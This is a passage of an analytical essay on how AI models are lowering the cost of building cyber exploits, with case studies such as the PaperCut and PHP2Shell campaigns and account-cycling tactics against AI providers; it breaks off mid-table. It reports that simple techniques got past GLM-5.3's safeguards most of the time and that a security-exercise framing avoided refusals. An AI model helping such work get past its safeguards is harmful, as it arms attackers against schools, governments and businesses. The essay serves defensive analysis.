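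Anyday does not say how many of the 200 gave an attacker control, how many attempts failed, or what the failures cost. In the one case it describes in detail, the attack raised an ordinary user's rights on a Linux machine for $48.65. A full exploit can therefore be very cheap, but this case may not be typical. The $25.42 median is better compared with Anthropic's $120 per Windows crash than with its $2,000 per Windows exploit. Anyday also checked public collections of exploits and found none for 80 percent of the flaws for which the model built a working exploit, so the model could not simply have copied those exploits.

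*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two academic benchmarks that support the distinction between crashing a program and taking control of it. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, grades models on 16 separate capabilities involved in exploiting 41 old V8 flaws. Every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of them, and no other model did so for any of them with the same tools. ExploitGym gives models two hours on each of 898 flaws in widely used software, with some protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

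To control the computer, an attacker who controls V8 must still escape Chrome's sandbox, a barrier that confines web pages. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Exploit Chrome V8 with High Success Rate* (2026), Brumley said in August that models could exploit V8 73 percent of the time, but that the leading ones had never escaped the sandbox.

### Why the price fell

Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that "a scarcity of elite attention" has protected most software, along with good engineering. His example is the code that displays fonts. Fonts are of no special interest in themselves, but leading exploit developers once learned in great detail how this code works because it handles data that an attacker can supply, which made it a way into browsers.

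Few people will put in that effort, and those who do choose valuable, prestigious targets. Routers, printers and hospital systems got much less attention, even though criminals could make money from them, because a reliable browser exploit paid better. Businesses came to rely on this lack of attention without necessarily knowing it. In the previous section's terms, R was high because few people could make a replacement, and they preferred more rewarding targets.

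Language models have much of the knowledge those people had to learn. They have absorbed how distant parts of a large program connect, from huge amounts of source code, and the published literature on kinds of flaws and how others have exploited them. The rest of the job is largely trying many paths through a program to find one that can be exploited, and a computer can check automatically whether an attempt worked. A model can make thousands of these attempts, which would bore a person. Ptacek estimates that researchers used to spend 20 percent of their time on computer science and 80 percent on "giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles".

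Ptacek's evidence includes a conversation with Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, whose team had used Opus 4.6 to find 500 serious flaws and had then validated them. Carlini had made many simple, repeated requests and had the model check its own reports, without the elaborate analysis tools Ptacek had expected such work to need.

Ptacek put his forecast to other experienced researchers. None disagreed with its direction, but two had doubts about how far it would go. One, at a large software company, thought that layers of protection would keep exploits difficult to build even after flaws became easy to find. Z.ai's results for its GLM-5.3 model give this view some support. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai reports that the model scores 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scores 54.4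 percent and Mythos 5 scores 78.0 percent. Z.ai acknowledges that its model is better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them in depth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Even the 54.4 percent is generous, because it counts anything the model achieved in any of three runs, according to the company's model page, *GLM-5.3*.

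The other doubter, whom Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, pointed out that many techniques have never been published, so models may not have learned them. ExploitBench provided a counterexample. Lee had privately discussed a plan for exploiting a V8 flaw with another expert, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan without a published description, and its exploit worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known ones depended on luck. Reliability matters to buyers of exploits because an attacker may get only one try. One case can't show how many unpublished techniques models can rediscover, but Ptacek's reply doesn't depend on that, because in his experience most exploit development isn't new science and the findings with the greatest impact tended to be boring.

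### Counting the attempts that fail

An attacker pays for failures as well as successes. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the computing cost of one success is

c / p.

Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, reports a small example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 exploited a heavily protected test program in just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but Heelan was running four attempts in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150.

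The gap between the price of a run and the cost of a successful exploit can be far larger. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested models on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In October 2025 they had GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws on a simulated blockchain, so nobody lost money. Each run cost an average of $1.22. The model found two exploitable contracts, so each success cost $1,738, more than 1,400 times the price of a run. The exploits brought in an average of $1,847 each, for an average profit of $109.

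Any extra expense would erase a profit that small, but both parts of the formula are improving for attackers. p rises as better models succeed more often, and an attacker can raise it further by skipping contracts that look unpromising. c falls as models do the same work with less computing. Over four generations of Claude models, the computing needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2 percent, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many exploits.

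Anthropic's Windows figure is harder to interpret because Xiao, Abbott and colleagues do not say whether the $15,700 includes attempts on the 13 flaws for which Mythos Preview built no exploit. If it does, $2,000 is a fair estimate of c/p for these flaws; otherwise, c/p is higher.

### The cost of preparation and labor

Prices reported from tests usually leave out a good deal of earlier work. The clearest accounting comes from Epoch AI, a research group that does not sell models or security products. Its *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 against the complete Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them, without saying which ones concern security. The model received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on that version's release date, according to KIberblick's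 *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). After an initial instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, it worked without help and chose the flaws itself.

GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 in computing per version. Each exploit was a web page that stole a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

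However, Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six successes. If the same preparation had worked for 50 releases, the average would have been under $3,000.

The $17,000 figure applies to an attacker starting from nothing, who has to pay for the preparation. An attacker who has already prepared and then loses an exploit mostly pays the $1,000 to replace it. Preparation costs therefore keep newcomers out but do little to restrain established attackers.

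Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in a similar way and failed, so there is no price per exploit to report. Ament and colleagues caution that the attempt might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. Still, it shows that a low price for exploiting one program may be a poor guide to the price for another, even when both programs do the same job.

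Cost estimates also often leave out human labor. Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit* describes how a researcher at the security firm used Opus 4.6 to build a Chrome exploit in April 2026. The computing cost $2,283 (Paganini, 2026, *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*). But the model needed heavy guidance and repeated correction, according to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, and the target was an outdated copy of Chrome's code inside the chat program Discord. Forty hours of a specialist's time at, say, $100 an hour would have cost more than the computing. The Epoch test six months later needed far less human help once it was under way, so labor costs are shrinking too.

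None of these prices covers the rest of an attack, such as choosing victims and avoiding detection, which may remain expensive.

### Who can get these prices

In June, the cost of an exploit built with Mythos Preview mattered little to most attackers, because Anthropic offered the model only to selected defenders. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models of that level to become widely available within six to 12 months, but it took about three, with Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported in late September that such models had arrived. In its tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Epoch's researchers presented their task as a security exercise and never triggered a refusal.

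Other evaluators estimate a similar delay between closed and open-weight models. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two open-weight models released in 2026 matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to 10 months for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index.

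Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's costs as about $15 per task for Opus 4.6, $6 for GLM-5.2 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that the compared models could solve reliably. The savings may not extend to the hardest exploits.

Anthropic has reported an even lower price for a full attack. According to Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site, a lighter version of GLM-5.3 assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Epoch spent about 5,000 times as much on Chrome without success, so the two tests probably had very different starting points. For example, only one of them may have started with a flaw that someone had already identified.

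Closed models have also improved since June. In Z.ai's published comparison, Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5 percent. So Anthropic's figure of $2,000 per Windows exploit is probably already too high for anyone with access to the strongest models.

### From price to replacement cost

The table compares the main prices. Only the last three are for something an attacker could use to take control or steal.

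| Test | What the model achieved | Computing cost | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xint, September | Found one flaw | $4.24 | Searches of code with no flaw; building an exploit |
| Anyday Security | At least a crash, starting from a patch | $25.42 (median) | Failed attempts; building an exploit, in an unknown share of cases |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows crashes | Crashed Windows, starting from a patch | About $120 | Building an exploit |
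| Xiao and colleagues, Windows exploits | Turned limited access into full control | About $2,000 | Getting onto the machine; perhaps failed attempts |
| Ament and colleagues | Stole a file through the full Firefox browser | About $1,000 | Most of more than $100,000 in preparation and testing |
| Xiao, Killian and colleagues | Stole money from a simulated smart contract | $1,738 | Labor and preparation |

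For an established attacker, $1,000 to $2,000 is a reasonable estimate of the computing part of R for some important targets. Any labor needed is extra. By the rule in the previous section, with P at 0.9 and S at 0.2, an attacker facing an R of $2,000 should be willing to risk a tool on any target worth more than $1,260. At the top price in the Marine Corps study, the threshold was about $1.2 million.

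That comparison exaggerates the fall because the Marine Corps prices came from a broker, and brokers pay most for zero-days. An exploit made from a public patch works on fewer machines each week, and an exploit that will soon stop working is not worth saving. Lowering P from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the threshold for a $2,000 exploit from $1,260 to $180.

The time an attacker loses while replacing an exploit has also fallen. Suppose a criminal uses an exploit once a day and loses it after ten days on average. The criminal is idle three quarters of the time if a replacement takes 30 days, but only a sixth of the time if it takes two days, the limit in Epoch's test. Having a spare ready would eliminate even that idle time, though a spare made from a public patch won't stay useful for long.

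Some parts of an exploit may still be expensive to replace once they stop working. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions all combined a flaw from Mozilla's upcoming fixes with a second flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. An attacker relying on the same combination would have lost the flaw that kept working from one release to the next, and would have had to find another like it or a different way past Firefox's protections. The $1,000 price predates that fix, so the next exploit may cost more.

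## Does finding and patching a flaw still disarm attackers?

A patch makes an exploit useless only on machines whose owners install it, and it gives attackers a clue to the flaw that they can use against everyone else. Security specialists use the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on affected systems.

Patching was usually worthwhile when an expert needed weeks to turn a fix into an exploit, because many owners had updated by the time attackers were ready. In a hypothetical case where half of the unpatched machines receive the update every 14 days, an attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit finds 23 percent of machines still vulnerable. An attacker who needs four days finds 82 percent, and one who needs four hours finds 99 percent. To hold the four-day attacker to 23 percent, owners would have to update 7.5 times as fast.

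In laboratory tests, AI models have built some exploits from patches within hours. In August 2026, an attacker did the same against real organizations.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes print management software. Customers who run it on their own Windows servers usually connect it to the directory of all the organization's accounts, and by default it has the highest privileges on the server, so a break-in can spread well beyond that machine. On August 27, the company published an advisory about two flaws. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), attackers had already been combining them as zero-days. The fix made that attack useless wherever customers installed it, but it also gave a second attacker the material for a much larger campaign.

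GreyNoise, which studies attackers through a network of decoy servers, reconstructed the second attacker's steps. On August 31 this attacker, who probably speaks Russian, set up an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the versions of PaperCut from before and after the fix. Within about 70 minutes, the attacker's AI agents, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were comparing the two versions and developing exploits, which they tested on patched and unpatched servers. The agents compiled lists of targets at the same time, and later built a practice network with its own PaperCut server and eight fake users.

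The attacker first broke into a real organization, in Australia, three hours and 55 minutes after creating the workspace. A little over two hours later, the attacker had full control of the organization's network.

The main campaign began the next morning. It reached 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2, the attacker had broken into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Almost half of the servers belonged to schools and other educational institutions, probably because they are PaperCut's main customers.

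The attacker got much less from most victims than these numbers suggest. GreyNoise counted 280 cases in which the attacker collected login credentials, 147 in which they took deeper system secrets, and only 12 in which they gained full control of the network. Those 12 are 3 percent of the identified organizations, but this doesn't mean the attacker failed at the rest, because they had not yet followed up on many of the break-ins. Where they gained full control, it took between five and 144 minutes. Some of the other organizations would presumably have prevented a full takeover, but the data can't show how many.

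At least one target's defenses worked. A web application firewall, which inspects traffic before it reaches a server, defeated the attack on a target behind the network company Cloudflare. The campaign against the other targets continued for almost another day.

An exploit made from a patch loses targets every day as administrators install the patch, so this attacker had reason to hurry however much effort the exploit had taken. The exploit took only an afternoon to make, which made it worthwhile to target print servers in the first place and meant that losing it would not have hurt much. The attacker did have a list of 28 countries to avoid, but the agents broke into 20 servers in eight of them anyway.

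Building an exploit can also take less than the four days that passed between the advisory and the campaign. Riley reports that the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. If the attacker had started on August 27, PaperCut's customers would have had a few hours to patch.

### A system that reads every patch

The PaperCut attacker picked out one advisory, but in November Google described a system that looked for an exploitable flaw behind every patch to popular web applications. Google's analysts found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed. As Riley describes it, the system continuously compared code from before and after each patch announcement, used several AI models to identify the likely flaw, and automatically ran the exploit it had drafted. Google called this the first known case of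 attackers turning patches into exploits without human involvement. Two months earlier, it had said it had seen no fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

The same server held data taken from victims, mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education, which shows that the operator was breaking into real systems. The data alone doesn't show how many of the break-ins began with an exploit the system had written, because the server also held scripts for guessing passwords. Another script removed back doors that rival attackers had left on victims' machines, which suggests the operator considered access to victims worth competing for.

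Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to point models at patched flaws than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch limits how much the models have to search. For now, according to Riley, systems that do this leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. But attackers lose little when one exploit is detected if the system can write another after the next patch.

State hackers are also using AI to build up stocks of exploits. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a North Korean group, APT45, sending a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them. The analysts judged that so many exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. A large stock of them gives an attacker something to try against almost any organization that is behind on its updates.

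### A zero-day caught before use

The May report also describes a flaw that defenders found before a planned mass attack. Several prominent criminal groups had been planning to exploit a zero-day in a popular open-source system administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check a user must pass after entering a password. The analysts reported the flaw to the tool's maker, and they say this "may have prevented its use".

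Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and build the exploit. The script was full of textbook-style explanatory comments and included a made-up severity score. These traces are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

However, the type of flaw fits the theory. The developer had written an exception into the login process that trusted something it should not have. Abusing such an exception doesn't cause a crash, so tools that search for crashes miss it. Language models can detect that the exception contradicts what the rest of the code is meant to enforce.

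Here the defenders burned a tool before the criminals had gained anything from it, which is the best result burning can achieve. How much the criminals lost is unclear. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, and any stolen passwords the groups had collected would have remained useful. If a model had largely developed the exploit, trying to develop another would also have taken little effort.

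### The PHP flaws

In October attackers got ahead of a fix for PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of the websites whose server language is known. Two flaws in PHP, which researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an outsider without an account take over a server. The flaws affected versions going back more than a decade.

Researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found the flaws in August, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the bug two years earlier. The August audit added a demonstration, made with an AI model, that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. The maintainers planned to release the fix on October 21 and keep the details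 secret until then.

On October 20 a user of the forum Hacker News made some of the details public. Public authorities in France, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna were among those who took websites offline while waiting for the fix. That night, about 16 hours before the patch, a decoy network run by the security company OffSeq received its first suspicious request, according to the company's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

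Amazon later found a sign that someone had known of the flaws even earlier. Moses, a chief information security officer at the company, announced that its decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit them on October 17, from an address belonging to an anonymization service. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Someone told of the flaws in confidence may have leaked them, which would be an ordinary failure of secrecy. Or the attacker may have found them independently, perhaps with a similar model, which would mean that AI is shortening the time that flaws stay secret.

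Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI had said AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may well be true, but the defenders' lead of about two months apparently ran out before they could release the fix.

Attacks rose steeply once the patch was public. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by late that evening. Yet *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that a day later nobody had tied any of this traffic to a confirmed break-in. The security company Defiant had blocked 74,000 attempts and found no compromise on any of the 5 million websites it protects.

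Break-ins became known within a week. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes them to a suspected China-linked group that had used AI to help combine the exploits. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) counts 24 compromised firewalls in four countries. There were millions of attempts but only about two dozen confirmed takeovers, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of harm.

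### What "time to exploit" measures

The usual measure of attackers' speed is the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack. A reader commenting on Schneier's September post about rumored flaws puts the current average at minus seven days, citing Mandiant's annual M-Trends report. Taken literally, this would mean that attackers typically use a flaw a week before the fix.

But an average can be negative even if owners usually have time to update. For example, if attackers first exploit eight flaws five days after disclosure and two zero-days 55 days before disclosure, the average is minus seven days, even though installing updates promptly would have protected owners against eight of the ten flaws.

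The answer also depends on what counts as exploitation, as the two autumn cases show.

| Flaw | First event counted | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | Attempt on Amazon's decoys | −4 |
| PHP | Attempt on OffSeq's decoys | −0.7 |
| PaperCut | Use as a zero-day | Below 0 |
| PaperCut | Working exploits built by researchers | Up to 1 |
| PaperCut | First break-in by GreyNoise's attacker | 4 |

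Better detection lowers the figure even if attackers do nothing differently. After Cisco disclosed a firewall flaw in March 2026, Amazon's researchers searched their decoys' records for any current or past use of it and identified a campaign by the Interlock ransomware group, according to AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls*. Searching old records can move the date of first use earlier but never later. Recent flaws also seem to be exploited faster because attacks that will happen next year are not yet in the records.

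The statistic also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, which used to be nearly all flaws. If AI leads attackers to build exploits for flaws they would once have ignored, most of the new exploits will come after a patch and raise the average, so the statistic could improve while defenders became worse off.

Measuring from when an attacker starts work avoids most of these problems, but it requires seeing into the attacker's systems, as GreyNoise could. Other evidence supports the same conclusion as the PaperCut case. Moses's team saw China-linked groups trying to exploit a flaw in the web software React within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

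### Do secret flaws still keep their value?

A patch can also disarm an attacker who has never used their tool, because someone else may find the same flaw. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) of Margin Research, a New York security firm that follows the market for exploits, argues that this is now the normal risk for anyone holding a zero-day in popular software. d'Antoine defines a half-day as an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, but that someone will probably find soon because AI models search the software so heavily.

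Part of the argument is that many of the best exploit developers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help train models on what they know. They know the most about popular, important software, so the models become best at searching for flaws in the programs that governments most want to break into.

A half-day is also a worse product than a zero-day used to be. Buyers usually can't inspect an exploit before paying, and now they face a greater risk that it will stop working soon, or that they or a rival already own the same one. Sellers have a new problem too, because a researcher who uses another company's AI model to find a flaw may expose the flaw to that company.

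Axelrod and Iliev's dice model gives a rough estimate of how much faster discovery would have to be to stop attackers from saving tools. With S at 0.2, the attacker waits for a roll of at least 4 when P is 0.9. The threshold drops to 3 when P falls below about 0.88, to 2 below about 0.70, and to 1 below about 0.46. The attacker would therefore use a tool at the first opportunity only if an unused tool had more than about a 54 percent chance of becoming useless each year. That is about four times the yearly risk of roughly 13 percent implied by the average lifespan in the RAND study.

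Whether it has risen that much depends on how many flaws there are to find. d'Antoine points out that the number of publicly reported flaws has soared in almost every major operating system and popular application. If a program contains 1,000 exploitable flaws and defenders find 100 of them a year at random, a given secret flaw has a 10 percent chance of being found that year. If it contains 150, the chance is 67 percent. But the search isn't random. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* observes that criminals are using the same class of models as Google's defenders. Similar models should tend to find the same flaws, so the half-day argument is stronger for flaws that attackers found with AI than for those a person found by an unusual route.

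If the argument is right, attackers should be using their exploits sooner. The PHP attempt on October 17 fits, because an attacker who knew that a fix was coming had nothing to gain by waiting. The planned mass attack that Google stopped in May also fits, but criminals whose stakes are constant would have used such a tool at once anyway. An earlier case complicates the argument because it predates the latest models. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reports that in 2025 Amazon's decoys caught an advanced group exploiting a Citrix flaw before its disclosure, and that the same campaign used an undisclosed Cisco flaw. An attacker who sends a zero-day to decoys is not saving it for a few important targets.

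Counts of zero-days don't settle the question either. The website Live in the Future reports that Google counted 78 zero-days exploited in attacks in 2024 and 90 in 2025, a modest rise. The 2026 total, the first to cover the period when models became good at building exploits, won't be complete until the year is over. Even a large increase would be ambiguous, because it could mean that attackers were emptying their stockpiles, that new attackers had acquired zero-days, or that defenders were catching more of them.

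By the same argument, anyone who still wants a lasting stockpile should probably look for flaws in obscure software, which fewer people search. Some attackers already seem interested in such targets. Google's May report describes a group it links to China asking a model for help with flaws in router software and in a file-transfer protocol used mainly by manufacturers. In Google's 2025 count, 48 percent of zero-days were in business products, many of which receive less scrutiny than phones and browsers.

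But obscurity may no longer protect a secret flaw for long. Researchers at the security company Forescout used simple instructions and AI agents to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, a little-known program that manages the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. They had already examined the program by hand and missed one of the four. The flaws had lasted because few people had looked for them, and looking has become easy. A hoard of flaws in obscure software is therefore safe only until somebody searches that software, and it also gives access to fewer targets worth attacking.

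### What shorter lives do to prices

Exploit sales are private, so most of the evidence on prices in 2026 concerns the factors that should affect them. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a flaw is worth only what someone expects to gain from using it, and that AI changes the timing for both attackers and defenders. Maintaining an exploit is a large expense that is easy to overlook. Ellis quotes Mark Dowd, a veteran exploit developer, who says that owners are "on a treadmill" because they must check after every update whether their exploit still works. Faster patching means more frequent checks, but a model could do much of the checking and repair.

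Suppose an exploit is worth the same to its owner every month it works, and its average life falls from 6.9 years to one. Ignoring discounting, a buyer should then pay about a seventh as much for it. Someone who needs uninterrupted access will have to buy about seven times as often, so total spending need not fall. But owners will lose less each time defenders find and patch a flaw, and that loss used to make them cautious. Attackers could therefore take many more risks even if the market stays the same size.

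Exploit prices could still rise for the hardest targets. If defenders use AI to remove most of the flaws in a well-protected program, the few that remain become harder to replace. D'Antoine expects the supply of half-days to swing quickly between glut and shortage.

### Keeping quiet until the fix is ready

Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret while they write and test the fix, and often warn a few large users in confidence. During this secret period, called an embargo, they assume that an outsider who hears a rumor still has weeks of work to do. That assumption can fail. In an example from Schneier, AI agents used by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml language, found an undisclosed flaw from a vague description. Schneier also quotes a comment by the software developer Simon Willison, who relays Madhavapeddy's point that discovery at this speed appears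 incompatible with the way open-source projects handle embargoes. Willison adds that developers need to work out new processes.

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 50 people has an independent 0.5 percent chance of letting something useful slip. The chance that the secret gets out is then 22 percent. If attackers become able to use vague hints, remarks that were once harmless can give the secret away, and if that raises each person's chance to 2 percent, the total rises to 64 percent. This is why informing fewer people, or informing them later, has become more attractive, even though it leaves the others less time to prepare.

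According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposes that projects develop fixes in private, release updates continuously, and use network filters to protect users until they can install the fix. Open-source projects depend on outsiders reading their code, so developing fixes in private is a sacrifice for them. Many volunteer maintainers also don't have access to the strongest models, so an attacker may be able to work from a hint about a flaw faster than they can.

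Still, the PHP case is weaker evidence against embargoes than it first seems. The flaw stayed secret, or nearly so, for about two months while the maintainers prepared fixes for four supported versions. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit it after the leak and millions after the official announcement. The partial leak evidently helped far fewer attackers than the patch did, so secrecy was still preventing most of the attacks up to the embargo's last day.

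### What a fix still does

A fix still protects an updated machine from the old exploit, and it also helps against attacks that start elsewhere. GreyNoise found that in some of the PaperCut break-ins, the attacker used two flaws from 2021 to take over the rest of the network. Organizations that had patched those flaws blocked that route, even though their PaperCut server was already compromised.

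Owners who cannot update are worse off than they were when building an exploit took weeks of skilled work. The owner of an old, unimportant server could then hope that nobody would bother. PHP's maintainers issued official fixes only for version 8.2 and later, so the release alerted attackers to a flaw in millions of lines of older code that would never be officially fixed.

Because a patch endangers those who are slow to install it, fixing a flaw that nobody is exploiting yet can do more harm than leaving it alone. In the earlier invented example, attackers need four days and find 82 percent of machines open. Suppose the worst case, in which they hit all of those machines, and anyone who found the flaw without the patch would hit every machine. Leaving the flaw alone would then do less harm until the chance that someone else had found it passed 82 percent. That would take about 29 years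 at RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year, but just over two years at a rate of 54 percent. Attackers ignore most patches, so the real figures are lower. As models shorten the time that flaws stay secret, the case for fixing them promptly gets stronger, even though each fix also arms more attackers.

Whether patching a flaw disarms attackers depends mostly on the target. An attacker who loses an exploit for a print server can make another in an afternoon, as soon as the next advisory appears. Patching still takes away something scarce when the software is as well protected as Chrome. Attackers who lose a way through Chrome's defenses may not be able to replace it at all, since Epoch's researchers spent about $100,000 looking for one without success.

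## What does an account ban cost an attacker now?

A ban takes effect faster than a patch because the company running the service can close an account without waiting for anyone to install an update. But the attacker may also recover faster, since they may only need to sign up again rather than find another flaw to exploit.

The attacker has to register a new account and pass whatever phone or payment check the service requires. The new account lacks the age and reputation of the old one, which may limit what the attacker can do with it. Any work in progress also stops until the attacker can continue it elsewhere.

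### The price of a phone check

Many services text a code to a phone number before they open an account, so anyone creating fake accounts needs a supply of numbers, which vendors sell openly. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks daily prices for these numbers in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of one verification over the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia.

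Phone numbers from Japan and Australia are expensive because of SIM card prices and rules requiring photo identification. The high price protects a service only if attackers need a number from those countries. Most readers won't notice that a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia, so its owner can buy the cheapest number available. A foreign number is conspicuous on WhatsApp and Telegram, where accounts are tied to visible phone numbers. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 percent for WhatsApp and 12 percent for Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

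Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with one large provider and more than 90 percent with another. If both charged the American average of $0.26, a working verification would cost $1.24 from the first and no more than $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms can recognize cheap virtual numbers, but a number from a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

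These prices are for social media and shopping sites. An account with an AI company may cost more, especially if it needs a paid subscription. Still, these prices suggest that a phone check alone adds little to R, the attacker's replacement cost.

AI did not cause these low prices. In 2022 a study co-written by Anton Dek, one of the index's creators, found that about ten euros would buy 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments for a typical post. The amount of work a single account can do has changed more, because an account may now give access to a model that can write exploits or run a break-in.

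### Age and reputation

Accounts sold as trusted cost more than a phone check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop selling "high trust" Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. The top price is roughly a thousand times the average price of an American phone check. Another shop sells several grades of TikTok account, including new accounts, identity-checked accounts, and accounts with a thousand followers.

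Attackers can also build up trust themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, which managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its software spent some time making each account look real before using it. But software can prepare many accounts at once while older ones are in use, so an attacker who keeps spares avoids most of the delay, as with exploits.

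### Accounts in bulk

In account cycling, attackers continuously replace banned accounts with new ones, usually automatically. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said groups it links to China were adopting the practice to access AI models. One of them, UNC6201, tried to use a public script that registered paid accounts with AI companies and immediately canceled them. Another, UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, combined accounts from several AI companies into a shared pool.

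Pooling accounts makes each one less important. If software spreads requests over 1,000 accounts, banning one removes a thousandth of the capacity, and the next request can go through another. The groups also disguise their traffic so that the accounts don't appear to belong to one customer, and they use free trials to save money. Google's analysts observed an attempt by UNC6201, which doesn't show how well the script worked.

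Better evidence on scale comes from campaigns to copy AI models. These campaigns use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but a competitor can do it without permission by sending the stronger model huge numbers of questions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's reply), an average of about 670 per account.

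Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies got it through resellers, who pass customers' requests through their own accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying campaign's requests with those of other customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

The same three companies appeared in Anthropic's September report, along with four others. Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It used two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic doesn't say how much work Alibaba lost in the move, but banning thousands of accounts evidently did not end the campaign.

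The companies differed widely in how hard they worked each account.

| Company | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
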